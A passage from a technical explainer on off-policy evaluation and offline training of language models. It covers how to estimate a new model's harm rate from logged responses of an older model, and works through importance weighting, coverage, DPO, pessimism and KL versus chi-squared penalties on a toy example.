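| Inverse propensity, counting harm | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Correct propensities, and coverage of harmful responses |
| Inverse propensity, counting safety | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | Correct propensities, and coverage of safe responses |
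| Self-normalised | 0.095 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Propensities correct up to a constant factor, and full coverage |
| Direct | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | A predictor that is accurate on the new model's responses |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Coverage, and either correct propensities or an accurate predictor |

The direct method has a standard error of zero only because the example has one prompt and a fixed predictor, and its estimate is wrong despite that precision.

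### Clipping and confidence bounds

The simplest way to control large weights is to cap them at some value M, replacing w with min(w, M). In the health-coaching logs described earlier, Ozolcer and Bae capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Capping lowers the variance but makes the estimate too low on average.

Capping the toy weights at 2 gives an average estimate of 0.04. With 100 records, the cap still reduces the typical total error from 0.080 to 0.063. With 1,000 records, the same cap is too tight and raises the error from 0.025 to about 0.060.

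Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, list several gentler alternatives. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Another replaces w with τw/(w² + τ), where τ is a setting, so that an extreme weight counts for less than a moderate one. Their own estimator works on the whole set of weighted rewards together:

V_LSE = (1/λ) · ln( (1/n) Σ_i e^(λ·w_i·h_i) ), with λ < 0.

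A very large w_i·h_i makes its exponential almost zero, which limits how far one record can move the estimate. With λ = −0.1, the toy logs with zero, one and two copies of H2 give estimates of 0.02, 0.075 and 0.13, compared with 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18 before. The estimate now changes less with each copy of H2, but it is too low on average.

Behnamnia and colleagues measured this trade-off by drawing samples from a heavy-tailed distribution with a true average of 1. With 100 samples, the ordinary average had a mean squared error of 1.32, against 0.07 for their estimator. But their estimator was about 16% too low at every sample size they tried, from 10 to 10,000. The lower error is worth that bias when choosing between advertisements, but an estimate of harm that is reliably too low could lead a developer to release a model that should be held back.

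Counting safety instead of harm reverses the direction of the error. Clipping or shrinking the weights then lowers the estimated safe share, which raises the harm estimate. It also makes a trustworthy upper bound possible. Let s = 1 − h, and cap the weights at a value M chosen before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value, the following holds with at least 95% probability:

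harm rate ≤ 1 − (1/n) Σ_i min(w_i, M)·s_i + M·√(ln 20 / 2n).

With M = 1.2, the 100-record log without H2 gives an upper bound of about 0.24. The bound holds, but it is far above the true value of 0.10. With 10,000 records, it would be about 0.115. The bound relies on correct propensities, since an error in μ could inflate the apparent safe share.

Confidence bounds can also determine which model to deploy. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound on each candidate policy's improvement over the current one. They choose the candidate with the highest bound, or keep the current policy if no bound is above zero. They widen the bounds to account for comparing several candidates, because the highest of many noisy estimates is often high by chance. A safety team could use the same rule with the harm rate as the outcome.

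### Rare harms

Estimating the rate of a rare harm takes a lot of data, even if the developer is willing to sample from the new model. If the model's harm rate is p, then n new responses contain no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. So if 3,000 responses contain no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 responses without a failure. Even then, a service with a million conversations a day could give up to 100 harmful answers daily.

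Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more data than bounding it. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p new samples, where p is the failure rate. If the model fails 1 time in 10,000, that is about a million samples.

Estimating the new model's harm rate can take far more or far fewer old records than new samples. For the same precision, the developer needs about 100·w̄/p old records, where w̄ is the average weight of the new model's harmful responses. In the toy example w̄ is 6.4, so the developer would need 6.4 times as many old records as new samples.

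Suppose instead that training made every harmful response a tenth as likely, so that w̄ is 0.1 and the harm rate falls from 20% to 2%. A log of 1,000 records contains about 200 failures, and weighting each by 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.0013. Matching that precision by sampling the new model would take about 12,000 responses. An unsafe model's log is therefore very informative about a safer model that makes the same mistakes less often, but the estimate may be wrong if the new model also makes different mistakes.

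*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same effect deliberately. The method alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer to a particular query. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. However, the method generates many new harmful outputs. Using a log from an earlier, less safe model instead could avoid this, although that model may be less similar to the new one than a version made for the purpose.

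A log with no failures gives weaker evidence about the new model than the same number of harmless new samples. If n old records contain no harmful responses, the old model's harm rate is probably below 3/n. The new model could give harmful responses up to W times as often, where W is the largest possible weight, so the bound on its rate is 3W/n. With W = 8 and 3,000 records, the bound is 0.8% instead of 0.1%. For free-form text, W is usually unknown and may be extremely large.

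### Why long responses are so hard

A language model writes one token at a time, so a response's weight is a product of token ratios:

w = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_<t) / μ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t is the part of the response before token t. Small differences multiply. Suppose that at every token the old model chooses between two options with equal probability, and the new model chooses between them 55:45. The token ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, with an average of 1 and an average square of 1.01. If the choices are independent, the average squared weight of a T-token response is 1.01^T.

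| Response length | Typical weight | Expected effective sample size of 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.90 | 82,000 |
| 200 tokens | 0.37 | 13,700 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.007 | 5 |

For responses of 1,000 tokens, the average weight is still 1 in theory, but nearly all records have tiny weights and a few have enormous ones that bring the average up to 1. Most logs of ordinary size lack some of those high-weight records, so a log of 1,000 such responses would often have an average weight well below 1. Counting safe responses instead of harmful ones no longer gives a useful answer, because the method would count the shortfall as harm even if the new model were harmless.

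*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with off-policy data, likewise concludes that plain reweighting of whole responses is impractical because the variance grows exponentially. A common remedy in training is to take the T-th root of the weight of a T-token response, which gives the geometric mean of its token ratios. This may stabilize training, but the result is no longer a correct weight, so using it doesn't give the new model's harm rate. For example, if every token ratio is 1.01, a 100-token response has a true weight of 2.7 and a 1,000-token response has one of about 21,000, but both get 1.01 after the root.

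### A test on real language models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested these estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They evaluated four alternatives, counting the old model as a fifth policy in the rankings:

- the same model with the same instructions but a different random seed
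- the same model with different instructions
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a model told to confuse and mislead the user.

Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score every response for quality and treated those scores as the ground truth. A judge model about 16 times cheaper also scored every response, and they used a sample of GPT-5's scores to correct the cheaper model's scores. They tested 13 estimators, varying the number of prompts and GPT-5 scores, and recorded how often each estimator ranked a pair of policies correctly.

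Self-normalised weighting got 38% of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights by making them a smooth function of the judge's score, which greatly increased the effective sample size but only raised accuracy to 47%. Sampling fresh responses from each model and scoring them with the corrected judge got 94% right. They call this approach "Direct", but unlike the direct method described above, it requires new text. Doubly robust estimates that combined fresh responses with the log also reached 94%, so including the log did not improve accuracy.

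| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | After stabilising | Old responses typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Landesberg and Narayan give the stabilised effective sample size as above 80% in some parts of their paper and above 90% in others. Their figures show it above 80% for all four policies but above 90% for only two. Even the lower figure made the weights look sound, but the rankings were close to random.

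In the top row, the new policy was the same model as the old one, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%. The effective sample size was instead 26%. The researchers suspect that the hosting service computed slightly different probabilities each time, and that these differences multiplied over each response. Storing the probabilities at sampling time and controlling the software, as the previous section recommends, should reduce this problem.

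It wouldn't fix the lack of coverage in the last column. Landesberg and Narayan call a response typical of the new policy if its average improbability per token falls within the range that covers 90% of that policy's own responses. They recommend relying on logs only if at least 70% of the old model's responses are typical of the new policy. Only 19% were typical of the larger model. The only policy that passed was the same model with a new seed, for which the old model's average would already have been the answer.

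Their error bound explains why low coverage matters. Take any set of responses T. Let α be the share of the new policy's responses that fall in T and β the share of the old policy's. Then

standard error ≥ (σ_T · α / √(β·n)) · √(1 + χ²).

σ_T is the smallest amount of random noise in the score of any response in T, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within T. The proof counts only the variance that comes from noise in the scores of responses in T. This variance is multiplied by the squared weights, and the average squared weight over T is (α²/β)(1 + χ²). If most of the new policy's responses fall in T but few of the old policy's did, β is small and the error has to be large.

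In the toy example, let T contain only H2, so that α = 0.08, β = 0.01 and χ² = 0. If labellers mark H2 as harmful 90% of the time, σ_T is 0.3 and the bound for 100 records is 0.024. If they always agree, σ_T and the bound are both zero, although the actual standard error is 0.08. The bound therefore does not measure the error from missing rare responses when a label depends only on the text, as it does with a fixed automatic checker.

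Stabilising the weights can reduce the standard error below this limit, because the estimate no longer has to be unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan argue otherwise, but their proof uses the true weights. In their experiment, stabilising made the weights so nearly equal that each new policy's estimate was probably close to the old model's average. That would explain why the stabilised estimates had a typical error of only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with fresh samples, but couldn't rank the policies.

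A simulation gives better evidence that faulty probabilities are not the only problem. It used artificial sequences whose exact weights were known. For medium and large changes in policy, the share of old responses typical of the new policy fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The error of the reweighted estimates grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error from fresh samples stayed near 0.01. Reweighting did much better when the change was small enough to keep that share above 70%.

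The experiment also shows how a predictor can fail on a new model. The corrected judge was accurate on average for three of the new policies, but overrated the deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. Its correction came from the old model's responses, which were rarely misleading on purpose. A harm classifier fitted to old failures could make the same kind of error on new failures.

All this concerns average quality, which differs little between good models. A drop in the harm rate from 20% to 2% might be easier to detect. But a harm rate often depends on a small number of unusual responses, and reweighting is least reliable for those. Releasing a chatbot based on such an estimate alone would be unwise.

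### Where old records can be enough

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that logs may be enough for short outputs, choices among tools and small changes in policy. In these cases the weights stay moderate. If a content filter answers only "allow" or "block", and the old version gave each answer at least 5% of the time on every input, no weight can exceed 20.

The health coach's small pilot is a real example because the coach chose among only a few tools and reply styles. Ozolcer and Bae used self-normalised weighting for a reward based on tool use and engagement, and a doubly robust estimator for satisfaction. They evaluated each turn separately and did not claim to measure a policy's effect over a whole conversation. The multiplication problem returns when an agent makes many such choices in a row. A later section covers this.

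For free-form text, the new model usually has to differ very little from the old one. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a minimum effective sample size of 30%. For 200-token responses, this allows an average squared token ratio of about 1.006, equivalent to shifting every 50:50 choice to 54:46. The change can be larger if it affects only a few tokens. For example, if training altered only the opening words of a refusal, most token ratios would be close to 1 and their product would stay manageable.

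Some changes have a known structure that keeps the weights small however long the responses are. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes N responses and a scoring program picks the best. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the weight of a logged response then depends only on its rank. If it scores higher than a fraction F of the model's responses to that prompt, and ties are negligible, its weight is N·F^(N−1), which never exceeds N. With N = 4, a median response gets a weight of 0.5, the best gets 4, and the expected effective sample size is 44% of the records.

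Working out the ranks requires additional samples from the old model, so the method still needs some new text. Those samples need no labels, and a log that already holds many responses to each prompt could supply them. The estimate is still useful because a higher score doesn't guarantee a better answer. On school-level mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the score of the chosen response kept rising with N, while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

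Another approach is to share information among similar responses. Kiyohara and colleagues replace the probability of an exact sentence with the total probability of its neighbourhood φ(s), in which closer sentences count for more:

w = π(φ(s)|x) / μ(φ(s)|x).

The old model no longer needs to have produced the exact sentence, only a similar one. Widening the neighbourhood of similar sentences lowers the variance, because the two policies overlap more within it, but raises the bias, because the sentences are less likely to have the same reward.

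They used these weights to learn which instruction to give a language model, not to measure harm. In a simulation with 1,000 possible instructions, their method did better with 500 records than the alternatives did with 8,000. When a real language model wrote film descriptions for a simulated audience, their method improved the reward about five times as much as other methods did on average.

Grouping works just as well on the toy prompt when the groups match the labels. If S and B form one group and H1 and H2 another, the weights are 1.125 and 0.5, and the average estimate is exactly 0.10, with a standard error of 0.02. But if H2 reads much like the bare refusal with one dangerous detail added, and is put in the same group as B, that group's weight is 1.23 and the average estimate falls to 0.03. Harmful and harmless answers often differ by a single quantity or step, so overall similarity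 of wording is a poor basis for grouping them.

The calculation also needs the probability of each neighbourhood, which Kiyohara and colleagues estimate by sampling sentences. *OTROPE* (2026) avoids response probabilities by using a technique called optimal transport to match labelled responses from the old model to unlabelled ones from the new model. This requires no new labels, but the new model still has to write the responses. A developer could accept that if the main concern is human exposure to harmful text, but not if the developer must avoid producing the text at all.

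## What the records cannot reveal

Most of the errors described so far shrink as the log grows, except those caused by responses the old model could never give. Training can make these errors worse by moving the new model towards responses that nobody has recorded or labelled.

### When a response can never appear

Take the new model from the previous section, which gives the common harmful answer, H1, 2% of the time and the rare one, H2, 8% of the time. Its true harm rate is 0.10. Suppose the old model ran with top-p truncation that removed H2, so that the log contains only S (refusal with safe help), B (bare refusal) and H1, at 50.5%, 30.3% and 19.2%. H1 is then the only harmful response in the log, and reweighting gives

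0.192 × (0.02/0.192) × 1 = 0.02.

In the previous section, H2 was missing only by chance, and a larger log would almost always have included it. After truncation, no log will include H2, however large it is. Collecting more data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. With a million records, the 95% interval would run from 1.99% to 2.01%.

The average weight is a partial warning. It settles at 0.92 instead of 1 because 8% of the new model's probability is on a response with no records. With 1,000 records, the shortfall is about six standard errors, so it is easy to notice. But the log would look the same if H2 were harmless and the true harm rate were 2%. The developer can conclude only that the rate is between 2% and 10%, and more records will not narrow that range. For long responses, the weights vary too much for the average to be useful even as a warning.

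If a log contains only copies of H1, the other three responses could each be safe or harmful, so eight combinations of labels fit the log equally well. A model that always gives S and a model that always gives H2 both avoid H1 completely, so the log gives no basis for choosing between them.

Suppose training removes H1 and keeps the old proportions among the rest. S rises to 62%, B to 37% and H2 to 1.2%, so the harm rate falls from 20% to 1.2%. This result depends on the old model already giving mostly safe answers. If S were harmful too, the same training on the same log would leave a harm rate of 63%.

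### Three strengths of coverage

*Coverage* is the extent to which the old model gave non-negligible probability to the responses the new model would give. Theorists usually measure it by the largest importance ratio, and a smaller value means better coverage. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare several versions of coverage, with the old model as the reference model (μ = π_ref).

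1. *Coverage of every policy.* C_all is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts, responses and policies. Some policy puts all its probability on the least likely response, so C_all is 1 divided by the smallest probability μ gives to any response. A low value means that the old model gave every possible response a fair chance.
2. *Coverage near the reference model.* C_KL(d) is the largest ratio among policies whose KL divergence from the reference, E_π[ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], is at most d. A low value means that the log covers whatever a model could say if it stayed fairly close to the reference.
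3. *Coverage of the best policy.* C_best is the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π* is the best policy. A low value means that the old model gave the best answers reasonably often, whatever else is missing.

The table gives the values for the toy prompt, with always answering S as the best policy.

| What the log has to cover | Old model can give all four responses | Truncation removes H2 |
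|---|---|---|
| Every policy | 100 | Infinite |
| Policies within a KL divergence of 0.1 | 8 | 2 |
| The best policy only | 2 | 2 |

A log of free-form text cannot practically cover every policy. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.1, the whole response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so C_all is at least 10¹⁰⁰. A log of ordinary traffic is much more likely to cover the best policy. For a log of H1 alone, the coverage coefficient for the best policy is infinite because the best answer never appears.

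### Why direct preference optimisation needs the most coverage

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a popular offline method that trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. A later section gives its loss. DPO has no separate reward model, and instead uses the trained model's own probabilities to define an implied reward,

r̂(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt,

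where β controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards in each pair. If training halved the probability of every recorded response, all those differences would stay the same, and so would the loss. But half of the model's probability would now be on responses that nobody has labelled.

Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the implied rewards themselves are nearly right, and not just the differences between them. Their counterexample goes like this:

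1. There are three possible responses, and the reference model only ever gives y₁ and y₂.
2. The policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty gives each recorded response a probability of π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r is the true reward. With rewards scaled suitably, these two probabilities add up to 1, so y₃ gets nothing.
3. Now take a model whose implied reward is too low by a small amount e on both recorded responses. Each one's probability is then π*(y)·exp(−e/β).
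4. These add up to exp(−e/β), which is less than 1. The remaining 1 − exp(−e/β) goes to y₃.

With β = 0.1 and an error of only 0.05, a model that fits the log almost perfectly gives y₃ in 39% of its replies, even if y₃ is a dangerous answer like H2. The reference model never gives y₃, so the KL divergence is infinite and the model's score on the objective (reward minus β times the KL divergence) is minus infinity.

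The proof shows that DPO's loss allows such a model, not that training will produce it. Without truncation, a real language model also gives every response a nonzero probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite. Song and colleagues also prove that coverage of every policy is enough to limit the shortfall from the best policy to the order of C_all·√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied reward on the log. But with a C_all of 10¹⁰⁰, that bound is too large to be useful.

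Sampling during training weakens the requirement. In the usual online method, the trainer fits a reward model to the same pairs, samples responses from the model being trained, and subtracts a KL penalty from their scores. The KL divergence is an average over the new model's own responses, so estimating it requires samples. If the model starts to give H2, H2 appears in the samples and its large ratio raises the penalty. DPO lacks this check because it computes ratios only for recorded responses.

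If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference can gain at most 2R in reward. The best policy for that reward model therefore has a KL divergence from the reference of at most 2R/β, and the log only has to cover policies within that distance. The shortfall is then on the order of C_KL·√ε. The scores must have a limit, because an unlimited score for y₃ would break the online method too. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, which sets such a limit.

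This advantage can be small. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20. In the untruncated toy example, even a model that always gives H2 has a divergence of only 4.6, so the two kinds of coverage are equally demanding. The gap between the methods is largest when the reference model gives a response zero probability, because any policy that can produce that response then has infinite divergence from the reference model.

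Song and colleagues built a hybrid method that trains on recorded pairs with DPO's loss and estimates the KL penalty from new, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid ended with a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and a GPT-4-judged win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. The method needs no labels for the new samples, but the model still has to write them throughout training, and some could be harmful.

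The trainer can do part of the check without sampling. Teacher forcing gives both models' probabilities for every possible next token at each point in a recorded response, so the trainer can see when probability shifts away from the recorded text. It doesn't show what the new model would write after leaving that text.

### Pessimism

Another approach, which theorists call *pessimism*, is to assume that poorly supported responses are worse than they look. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two options whose observed rewards include random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true average reward is 1 for option 1 and 0 for option 2. All but one of the records are of option 1.

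Picking the option with the higher observed average goes wrong whenever the single observation of option 2 happens to be above about 1. In a large log this has a probability of about 16%, and adding more records of option 1 doesn't reduce it. The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each option's average and picks the highest result. The penalty for option a is

√(2 ln(4A/δ)/N_a),

where A is the number of options, N_a is the number of records of option a, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 for option 1 and 3.2 for option 2. Option 2 now wins only if its one observation is above about 4.1, which happens roughly once in 50,000 logs.

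With this rule, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of C_best/ε² records, ignoring logarithmic factors. The log needs to cover only the best policy, rather than every policy, because the penalty keeps the learner from choosing policies the log covers poorly.

The problem also occurs in practice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, recounts experiments in which standard methods trained on a fixed dataset did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the data, and the gap widened as the dataset grew.

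A pessimistic learner cannot find a good answer that is missing from the log. If the old model had never given S, the learner would choose the bare refusal. It could still improve on the old model by moving H1's probability to B, but it would have no guarantee of getting close to the best policy. Rawat's claim that no algorithm can guarantee to beat the old policy without coverage of the best one is therefore too strong as a general rule.

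Pessimism also doesn't help when the log contains only H1. S and B have no records either, so the rule penalises them as heavily as H2. The only well-supported response is H1, which is known to be harmful.

### Why a KL penalty is not enough

Counting the records of each response doesn't work for free-form text, where almost every response is unique. Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to keep the model near familiar responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak to count as pessimism.

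The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β). If rewards range from 0 to R, training can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), which is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 replies, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0. The trained model would give that response 69% of the time.

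Huang and colleagues add a *chi-squared* penalty, which uses the ratio itself where KL uses its logarithm:

KL: E_π[ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]  
Chi-squared (apart from constants): E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The logarithm of 22,000 is only 10, so KL penalizes a huge increase in probability only lightly. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces the largest possible multiplier on a response's probability from about exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β, which is 11 in this example. The model would then give the wrongly scored response about 0.09% of the time.

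The chi-squared penalty also measures the right kind of uncertainty. Let e be the reward model's error on a response and w the importance ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e|] = E_μ[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_μ[w²]) · √(E_μ[e²]).

The last factor is the typical error on the log, which the developer can estimate. The factor before it shows how much larger the average error can be on the new model's responses. E_μ[w²] equals E_π[w], which is the chi-squared penalty when μ = π_ref, so penalising it penalises the possible error in the reward. E_μ[w²] is also the inverse of the effective sample size as a share of the log. It is 1.66 for the new model in the toy example with H2 back in the log, which matches the effective sample size of 60% in the previous section.

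Huang and colleagues compare the penalties on an example with four responses, which can be put in safety terms. With n = 1,000, it is as follows:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre but safe | 50% | 0.5 |
| Rare and excellent | 0.05% | 1 |
| Rare and harmful | 0.05% | 0 |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 |

About 14% of logs with 1,000 pairs contain neither of the rare responses. Suppose the developer knows that one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. The developer can't find out from such a log, so the fitted reward may swap the two values. If it does, the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.05 gives the harmful response 96% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 0.5%, and the policy gives the safe response 99% of the time.

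A larger β makes the KL penalty safer here. At β = 0.1, the harmful response has a probability of 13%. But a larger β also keeps the model closer to the reference model even when the reward is right, and Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no value of β works well. Raising the probability of recorded responses alongside DPO, a common remedy, can fail in the same way.

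Their own method changes one line of DPO, replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clipping the result. It needs no new samples. They prove that it falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most about

K · √(C/n),

where n is the number of pairs and C is the average of π/π_ref under the comparison policy. For always answering S in the toy example, C is 2. So the method competes with any policy the log covers well, even if coverage is terrible elsewhere.

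The guarantee requires that the reference model produced the recorded pairs, that the class of models being trained includes the ideal policy, and that preferences follow the *Bradley–Terry* model, in which the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))). The factor K grows as exp(2R), which is about 7 when R = 1 but about 22,000 when R = 5. The first condition is a problem for archives of old failures, since a penalty on distance from π_ref does not measure distance from the model that produced the records.

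A newer result weakens the case against KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves that an offline method with a KL penalty and no pessimism can learn a good policy for tasks with several steps and a limited number of situations. The bound on the number of records includes a factor of exp(ηH(H + 1)), where H is the number of steps and 1/η is the strength of the penalty. With five steps and η = 1, that factor is about 10¹³. The bound is only an upper limit, so the method might need far fewer records in practice. Adding pessimism removes the factor from the bound. With or without pessimism, the log has to cover the best policy. Hao and colleagues also count the KL penalty as part of the goal, whereas Huang and colleagues judge policies by reward alone.

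### What new samples would add

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how much a learner gives up by never collecting new responses. They compare learning from a fixed set of preference pairs with a version of DPO that samples and labels a new batch from each updated model. To get within a distance ε of the target policy's parameters, the number of labelled pairs is on the order of

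offline: C/ε²  
on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε).

Here R limits how far the target's parameters can be from the starting model's, and C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target. Kim and colleagues often shorten the on-policy figure to C·ln(1/ε), but the R²/ε² term takes over when ε is small. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, C = 10,000 and R = 5 give these totals:

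| Target error ε | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

In on-policy training, each update brings the model closer to the target, so its next batch contains more of the responses that matter. The starting model's poor coverage therefore increases the data needed mostly at the start, when the first batch needs about C pairs. In offline training, poor coverage increases the data needed at every level of precision. A response that the starting model almost never gives is hard to learn about with either method.

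These results rest on strong assumptions. The policies are *linear softmax* policies, which multiply the starting model's probabilities by exp(θ·φ(x, y)) and rescale them, where φ is a fixed list of features and θ is the weights to learn. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model without labelling mistakes, and some θ matches the target exactly. The target's responses must vary in every feature, and C must grow with distance in a reasonably regular way. C compares the spread of features under the two policies, so it can be much smaller than the largest importance ratio. The offline figure is a worst case, and error in θ doesn't measure how often the model causes harm.

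The on-policy saving comes from generating and labelling tens of thousands of new responses, which a developer working from old records wants to avoid. Kim and colleagues also describe a compromise in which half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution chosen in advance to spread evenly over the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on C. This suggests that deliberately chosen examples can make up for poor coverage, but the method still needs new responses from the model in training, and an even spread over the features might include harmful examples.

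### When generalisation can fill the gap

The strictest coverage results treat each response as unrelated to the others. But a language model uses the same weights for all responses, so training on one changes the probability of many others, which can partly make up for missing records.

Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose two features are [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1] respectively. The true reward is the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two reward weights in the opposite order, but its conclusion holds only with the order used here.) The log contains only y₁ and y₂, and people nearly always prefer y₂.

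From the recorded preferences, the learner can infer that moving from y₁ to y₂ adds 4.5 to the reward. Moving from y₂ to y₃ repeats that step, so a linear model correctly predicts that y₃ is better still. With β = 5, the trained policy gives y₁ 11% of the time, y₂ 26% and y₃ 64%. The model improved even though both recorded responses, including the preferred one, became less likely.

A different measure of coverage explains why this works:

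φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y), where Σ = E_μ[φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ].

The score is small when y's features vary a lot in the log. If y₁ and y₂ each make up half the log, both score 2 and y₃ scores 10. The log supports predictions about y₃ less well than predictions about y₁ or y₂, but y₃'s score is still finite, whereas its importance ratio is infinite.

Song and colleagues also tested this in simulations. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 training pairs came from 50 of those responses. DPO and an online method both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the second, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen responses, but their rewards were random, so nothing in the data justified the increase.

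The same reasoning can lead to a harmful answer. Let y₁ be a bare refusal, y₂ a refusal with some safe detail, and y₃ a fully detailed answer to a dangerous request. People prefer y₂ to y₁, so the log is identical to the one in the example, and the linear model again puts 64% of its probability on y₃. The assumption that more detail is always better is false here, but no amount of data on y₁ and y₂ could show that.

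Recorded failures are valuable here because they show where a trend stops, as when a labelled copy of H1 shows that some detailed answers are harmful. Training against H1 will also make H2 less likely if the model represents the two similarly. But it will suppress S too if the model represents S and H1 similarly because both discuss the same topic at length. Recorded good answers on that topic can help the model distinguish S from H1.

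## Training on good responses and on predicted rewards

The simplest way to train on a log that contains failures is to delete them and imitate the rest. More refined methods weight each response by its reward, or train a model to predict rewards and favour responses with high predicted rewards. Most of these methods never directly lower the probability of a recorded response. This makes them stable, but leaves much of the information in the failures unused.

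### What a failure contributes to each loss

The imitation methods all minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ_i c_i · ln π(y_i|x_i),

and differ mainly in the training weight c_i that each record gets:

- *Filtered fine-tuning* sets c to 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest.
- *Reward weighting* sets c to the reward, on a scale with no negative values.
- *Advantage weighting* starts from the advantage A = r − V(x), where V(x) is the expected reward for that prompt. To avoid negative weights, the trainer either drops every record with a negative advantage or uses e^A as the weight.

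If training fits the log perfectly, π(y|x) is proportional to μ(y|x)·c. The table shows the result for the toy prompt, where the old model's harm rate is 20%.

| Method | Weight on S and B | Weight on H1 and H2 | Harm rate after a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating everything | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Filtering | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Reward weighting, scores of 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Reward weighting, scores of 10 and 9 | 10 | 9 | 18.4% |
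| Positive advantages only | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| e^A, with A standardised as in GRPO | 1.65 | 0.14 | 2.0% |

A failure with zero weight contributes nothing to training. If the weight is positive, the model learns to imitate the failure, though less than it imitates a good response. A judge that rarely uses the bottom of its scale can give failures a high weight, as in the row with scores of 10 and 9.

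Filtering makes H1 rarer because probabilities add up to one, so raising the probabilities of S and B lowers those of the other responses. If the model consists of four adjustable scores, as in the first section, the downward push on H1 starts at 0.19 × 0.80, or about 0.15, and fades as H1 becomes rare. Under the signed offline update in that section, the push stayed at about 0.30 indefinitely. Because filtering uses no negative weights, the loss can't fall below zero, so the trainer can't lower it indefinitely by driving some response's probability towards zero.

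But the indirect push depends only on how likely a response is. The probability of a good answer missing from the log would fall just as fast as that of an equally likely harmful one. In a real network, S and H1 may also share a topic and much of their wording, so training on S could make H1 more likely for a while.

Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose half of the traffic is easy prompts, which the old model fails 5% of the time, and half is hard prompts, which it fails 90% of the time. After filtering, hard prompts make up less than 10% of the training data. Prompts with no accepted response disappear, although those are the prompts on which the model most needs to change.

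### Reward weighting

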